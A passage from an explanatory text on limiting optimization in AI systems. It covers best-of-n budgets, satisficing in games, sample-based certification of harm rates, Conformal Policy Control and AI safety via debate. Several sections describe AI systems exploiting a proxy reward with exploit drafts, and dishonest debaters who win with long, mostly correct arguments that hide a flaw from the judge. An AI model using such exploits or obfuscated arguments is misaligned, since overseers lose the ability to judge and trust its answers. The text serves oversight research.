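Fresh comparisons might also justify a larger budget, since the rule from Aouad and colleagues lets n grow in proportion to the data. But their proof assumes that designers choose which responses to compare without information about their quality. Comparisons between the improved model's answers don't meet this assumption, because training has already selected those answers for their scores. Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work.

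### Pressure to raise the budget

Several pressures push n upwards after designers set it. Computing gets cheaper, the proxy score keeps rising with n, and a team with a good reward model can point to gains like the 24 points that Gemma made with Skywork. Some of the search also happens outside the system. A customer service agent who asks the assistant for ten versions of a reply and keeps the most convincing one adds another round of selection. If the agent and the reward model both overrate a confident tone, the second round compounds the error of the first.

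Even a cautious procedure for choosing n can be sensitive to the range of values available. When Schweisthal and colleagues added n = 512 to the options for their safer rule, which had previously stopped at 256, the share of trials in which the rule lowered Qwen's accuracy rose from 14% to 33%.

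## Which kind of target is easier to check?

An engineer who limits an assistant's search also has to check that its replies meet the target. It is easier to check that a draft scores at least 0.8 than to check that it is the best possible draft, because the engineer only has to score that draft instead of ruling out a higher score for every other text the assistant could write.

### One option or every alternative

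Suppose a delivery company wants a round trip of at most 1,000 kilometres through 20 towns. Anyone can check a proposed trip by adding up 20 distances. Showing that it is the shortest trip means ruling out about 60 million billion others. Good software can often do this without measuring each one, but nobody knows a method that gives a short proof for every set of towns. The threshold is easier to check only when some trip meets it, because showing that none does also means ruling out every trip.

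Some problems have short proofs of optimality. Simon's diet problem is a *linear program*, in which the cost and the nutrients rise in proportion to the amount of each food. Suppose that bread and beans both cost €3 a kilogram. A kilogram of bread contains 1 unit of protein and 2 of iron, a kilogram of beans contains 2 of protein and 1 of iron, and the diet needs 8 of protein and 10 of iron. Four kilograms of bread and two of beans meet these needs and cost €18. No cheaper diet can meet them, because the diet needs 18 units of protein and iron combined, and both foods supply these at €1 a unit.

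The proof works by putting a price on each nutrient. By the duality theorem, every linear program with an optimum has a proof of this kind. A reward model's scores for all possible texts don't have such a simple structure, so an engineer can't expect a similar proof that one draft is the best.

### Thresholds when someone else moves too

A strategy's results often depend on what others do, so even checking a threshold can require checking many possible responses. In *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games*, Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi (2021) studied games in which two players move a token around a network of states. Each move has a cost, and later costs count for less. With a discount factor of 2, each cost counts half as much as the one before. One player tries to minimize the total and the other tries to maximize it. Optimizing means calculating the exact total that both players can guarantee.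 Satisficing means checking whether, for example, the minimizing player can keep the total at or below a threshold.

The usual way to find the optimum is to compute the best result for a game of one move, then two moves, and so on. Bansal and colleagues proved that the number of these rounds needed can grow in proportion to the number of states. Each round examines every possible move, and the numbers get longer with more rounds. In a game with 200 states and a discount factor of 2, the exact optimum can be a fraction whose denominator has about 60 digits.

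Testing a threshold with the same method is no faster in the worst case. The calculation can stop early if the threshold is far from the optimum, but it takes as long as before if the two are close, and nobody knows beforehand how close they are.

The researchers found a faster test that replaces the exact total with a small whole number. Suppose the threshold is 0, the discount factor is 2 and every cost is between −5 and 5. The program starts at 0, and after each move it doubles its number and adds the new cost. If the number rises above 5, later moves can't bring the total back down to the threshold. If it falls to −5 or below, later moves can't raise the total above the threshold. For example, costs of 2 and 3 give 2 × 2 + 3 = 7. The total so far is 2 + 3/2 = 3.5, and later moves can lower it by at most 2.5, so it will stay above 0.

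The program therefore needs to track only ten numbers, from −4 to 5, and two final verdicts. For a fixed threshold and range of costs, its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the game. In tests on 291 games, the optimizer solved only games with fewer than 200 states, while the threshold method solved some with more than 50,000. The researchers also ran both methods on a series of games that doubled in size, with a limit of 500 seconds per run. The threshold method's running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of states, and the optimizer's grew much faster.

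The comparison covers only one way of optimizing. The fast test also needs a whole-number discount factor, so each step must count at most half as much as the one before, and most applications need the weights to shrink more slowly. *Synthesis from Satisficing and Temporal Goals* (Bansal, Kavraki and colleagues, 2022) extended the threshold approach to fractional discount factors. Its algorithm also handles strict rules about the order of events, such as requiring a robot to return to its charger after every delivery. An earlier approach that optimized the rewards under such rules had not produced a sound algorithm.

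In these games, everyone knows the true costs. Checking a score quickly doesn't help if the score is wrong. The email assistant's exploit passes any threshold up to 2, so somebody has to look at the actual replies.

### What a sample can certify

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 random drafts from the base distribution and find nothing harmful. If harmful drafts made up 0.1% of the base, a sample of this size would contain none with a probability of only

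0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05.

The reviewers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the base's harm rate is below 0.1%. If the assistant makes no draft more than ten times as likely as the base does, the assistant's harm rate is below 1%, by the same argument that gave the quantilizer its bound. This holds for a 0.1-quantilizer and for best-of-ten, whatever proxy ranks the drafts, and the reviewers don't have to read any of the selected replies.

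A looser cap requires a larger sample:

| Largest increase in a draft's probability | Harmless drafts needed to certify a harm rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| None | 300 |
| 10 times | 3,000 |
| 100 times | 30,000 |
| 1,000 times | 300,000 |

No sample size is enough to check the argmax in general, because the argmax always returns the same draft, however rare that draft is in the base. If the base writes that draft one time in a billion, the reviewers would need 300 billion harmless drafts, and they usually don't know how rare the draft is.

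They could test the selected replies directly, and 300 harmless ones would certify a rate of harmful replies below 1%. This works even for a system that maximizes, but the result applies only to the system tested, so they would have to repeat the test after more training or a larger search. Selected replies may also be harder to judge, because selection by the proxy could have favoured the ones that look convincing. Testing a sample from the base avoids this problem, and the result applies to every later system that stays within the cap.

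The email assistant would probably fail the test. Exploits make up exactly 0.1% of its drafts, so reviewers who checked 3,000 drafts would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they found three, the expected number, they could be 95% confident only that the base rate is below 0.26%, and therefore that a tenfold cap keeps the assistant's rate below 2.6%.

The certificate depends on reviewers recognizing harm. If they notice only half of the harmful drafts, a clean sample of 3,000 shows that the base rate is below 0.2%, not 0.1%. If they never notice a certain kind of harm, such as false advice about an unfamiliar appliance, the sample provides no evidence about it. The emails in the test also have to resemble those the assistant will receive, because a new product could suddenly make harmful drafts common. For long tasks, the cap has to apply to the whole sequence of actions, because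 tenfold caps on separate steps multiply.

A certified rate of 1% may also be far too high. If a single harmful reply could cause a disaster, the designers might want a rate below one in a million. With a tenfold cap, certifying that rate would take 30 million harmless drafts.

### Setting the cap from a safe system's records

So far the designers have chosen a cap and then worked out how many drafts to read. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from records of a safe system's actions and the highest level of harm the user will accept, then calculates how far a new, untested system may depart from the safe one.

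If p₀ is the safe policy and p is the new one, they use

min( p(x), β × p₀(x) ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A very small β gives the safe policy, and a very large β gives the new one.

Because the formula divides by Z, an action can become more than β times as likely as it is in the base. Suppose a new version of the email assistant sends exploits 90% of the time. With β at 10, the formula cuts their share from 0.9 to 0.01, but ordinary drafts have a share of only 0.1. Dividing by Z, which is 0.11 here, makes exploits 9% of the replies, about 90 times their rate in the base. β has to be about 1 to bring them down to 1%.

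The method sets β by using the records to estimate the harm that each value would lead to. If a policy makes a recorded action five times as likely, any harm from that action counts five times. To allow for harms missing from the records, the method adds an imaginary action with the worst possible harm and the largest possible weight. Suppose that 990 records contain no harm, that their weights average 1, and that the largest possible weight is 10. The estimated harm rate is then

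10/(990 + 10) = 1%.

The method starts from a low β and raises it until the estimate would exceed the user's limit. Simply choosing the most ambitious policy that looks safe would favour policies whose harm the records happen to understate, which is another form of the optimizer's curse. Prinster and colleagues prove that, with their method,

expected harm ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε.

Here α is the user's limit, B is the worst possible harm, and ε measures the relative change in the chosen β when one record is replaced by another. If α is 5%, B is 1 and ε is 0.01, the expected harm is at most about 6%.

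In the example, 990 records were enough, while the certificate for a tenfold cap needed 3,000 drafts. But the guarantee is weaker because it covers only the average over possible sets of records, so an unlucky set could lead to a policy that exceeds the limit. The theorem also assumes that the safe policy is within the limit and that future situations resemble past ones. Calculating the exact weights takes too long, so the experiments use approximations that the theorem doesn't cover.

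In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial test that resembles the design of biological molecules. Without any control, the share of sequences that broke the test's rules soon rose above 80%. The method kept this share lower and still let the model improve its proposals. Some of the controlled models did slightly better than the uncontrolled one, probably because they wasted fewer attempts. But these models were allowed to break the rules more than 60% of the time, which would be unacceptable in an assistant that gives safety advice.

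The researchers also used the method to choose training examples for three prediction tasks, allowing at most 20% of the choices to break a constraint. The method stayed within that limit, and the predictions improved. In a separate test, a related method removed doubtful claims from a chatbot's medical answers and kept the share of false claims among the rest at or below the chosen level.

### Debate between perfect players

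People may not recognize harm in a complicated plan or a long computer program. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI systems to argue about an answer while a human judges who wins.

Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday, and one debater, Alice, answers "Alaska". The judge can't tell whether a better destination exists. The other debater, Bob, wants to win, so he names a better one if he can. If the judge can reliably compare any two destinations, Alice can win only by naming the best one at the start. The judge makes one comparison, and Bob's failure to find anything better is evidence about all the alternatives, though its strength depends on how well he searched.

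Debate can also break up a long calculation. There are 78,498 prime numbers below a million. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499. Bob challenges her, and she has to give separate counts for the numbers below and above 500,000. If these don't add up to her total, the judge can see the mistake. If they do, at least one must be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits the range for that count in half, and so on. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

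Irving and colleagues proved that debate between perfect players can settle any question in PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The time the judge needs is limited in the same way. A judge who only checks one system's answer can settle questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify, such as finding a round trip under 1,000 kilometres.

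"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment in which two programs revealed pixels from a picture of a handwritten digit, each trying to convince an image classifier of a different answer. With six pixels, the classifier was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% without the debate. This was encouraging, but finding a revealing pixel is much easier than finding the flaw in a long argument.

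### Flaws that neither debater can find

The theorem sets an ideal target for the debaters, since a perfect Bob finds any flaw that exists. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people, who often couldn't find the flaw. A dishonest debater could make a long argument in which almost every step was correct, and the honest debater would know the conclusion was wrong without knowing which step to challenge.

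One example is a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it has factors, but finding them is far harder. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't say which without finding a factor.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would cause trouble, because a judge could learn to distrust its form. But they could construct less obvious arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. The dishonest debater keeps adding relevant claims that sound plausible and have about an even chance of being true if the conclusion is false. With enough of these claims, some are probably false, and together they can support the wrong answer.

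Honest arguments can be long too, so the judge can't reject every long argument. If one step in a thousand is wrong, checking 50 random steps finds the error only 5% of the time. The judge can rely on the argument if it is short enough to check in full, or if its conclusion would hold despite a few mistakes.

The 2018 theorem was still correct, but it relied on debaters that nobody can build. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate with realistic debaters is limited to a much smaller class called MA, roughly the questions that have a written proof the debaters have the computing power to produce and check. An expert may know an answer from long experience but be unable to write such a proof for a layperson.

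### Protocols for limited debaters

Researchers then looked for rules that would let an honest debater win without unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a moderate number of steps, even if a dishonest opponent uses exponentially many.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a version of debate for calculations that include uncertain human judgments. One debater, Alice, goes through the whole calculation one step at a time. At each step she states the probability that the next result is 1 rather than 0, and she and the other debater, Bob, combine random numbers to pick the result, so neither can control it. Bob can stop the process at any step and say that Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then estimates that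 one probability from repeated samples and decides who is right. If Alice's original claim is true, she has a strategy that wins at least two thirds of the time, whatever Bob does.

Bob no longer has to search for a hidden flaw, because he can see and check every step. But Alice has to write out the entire argument in a form people can judge. For a large program, this might mean explaining why every line works. Judging can also take a lot of work. In Holland and colleagues' version, settling one disputed step takes tens of millions of samples, even when the final answer isn't very sensitive to small errors, so in practice a model would have to stand in for the person. They also point out that a correct verdict doesn't control what else the debaters convey through the arguments they choose.

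Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to avoid writing everything out. Alice, the prover, divides her argument into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice picks one claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this process on that claim until they reach a question that a person can answer. Alice gains points if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses points if she is wrong.

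Suppose Alice's argument has ten claims, exactly one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gets

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

If Alice can't find a flaw either, she can't exploit it. More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, using a limited multiple of Alice's computing power, can choose probabilities that she can't tell from the truth.

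An honest Alice can still lose if small doubts about her claims add up to a large doubt about her conclusion. The proof therefore requires a *stable* argument, which means that if each claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρ × ε of being wrong, for some small number ρ. A chain of ten claims that must all be true has a ρ of 10. If two thirds of studies support a drug, the argument that most studies support it has a ρ of 4, however many studies there are. Without a stable argument, the protocol may reject a true answer, but Bob can still defeat a false one.

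The guarantee is weak for long debates. An honest Alice is guaranteed an average payoff of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds. If ρ is 4 and there are five rounds, this is 1/4,096. The computation Bob needs grows with the square of the precision required to detect such a small payoff, and also with 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each division. For two claims, 2^(3q) is 64, but for ten it is about a billion. The researchers also had to correct their main theorem because an earlier version defined stability in a way that didn't support the proof.

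The protocol makes the result of training easier to check. If the questions have stable arguments that Alice can make, training should settle on correct answers. If they don't, her average payoff falls below a known level, so engineers can tell that training has failed even if they don't know the right answers. Nobody has shown how many important questions have such arguments.

A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), considers how much the judge has to read. Alice writes down the result of every step in a calculation made of simple logical operations, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads that step's location, result and two inputs. For a calculation with a million steps, this comes to about 23 bits, less than three letters of ordinary text. The paper proves that the judge needs to read only a similarly small amount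 to settle any question that debate between all-powerful players can decide efficiently. Limited debaters might still be unable to work out which step the judge should read.
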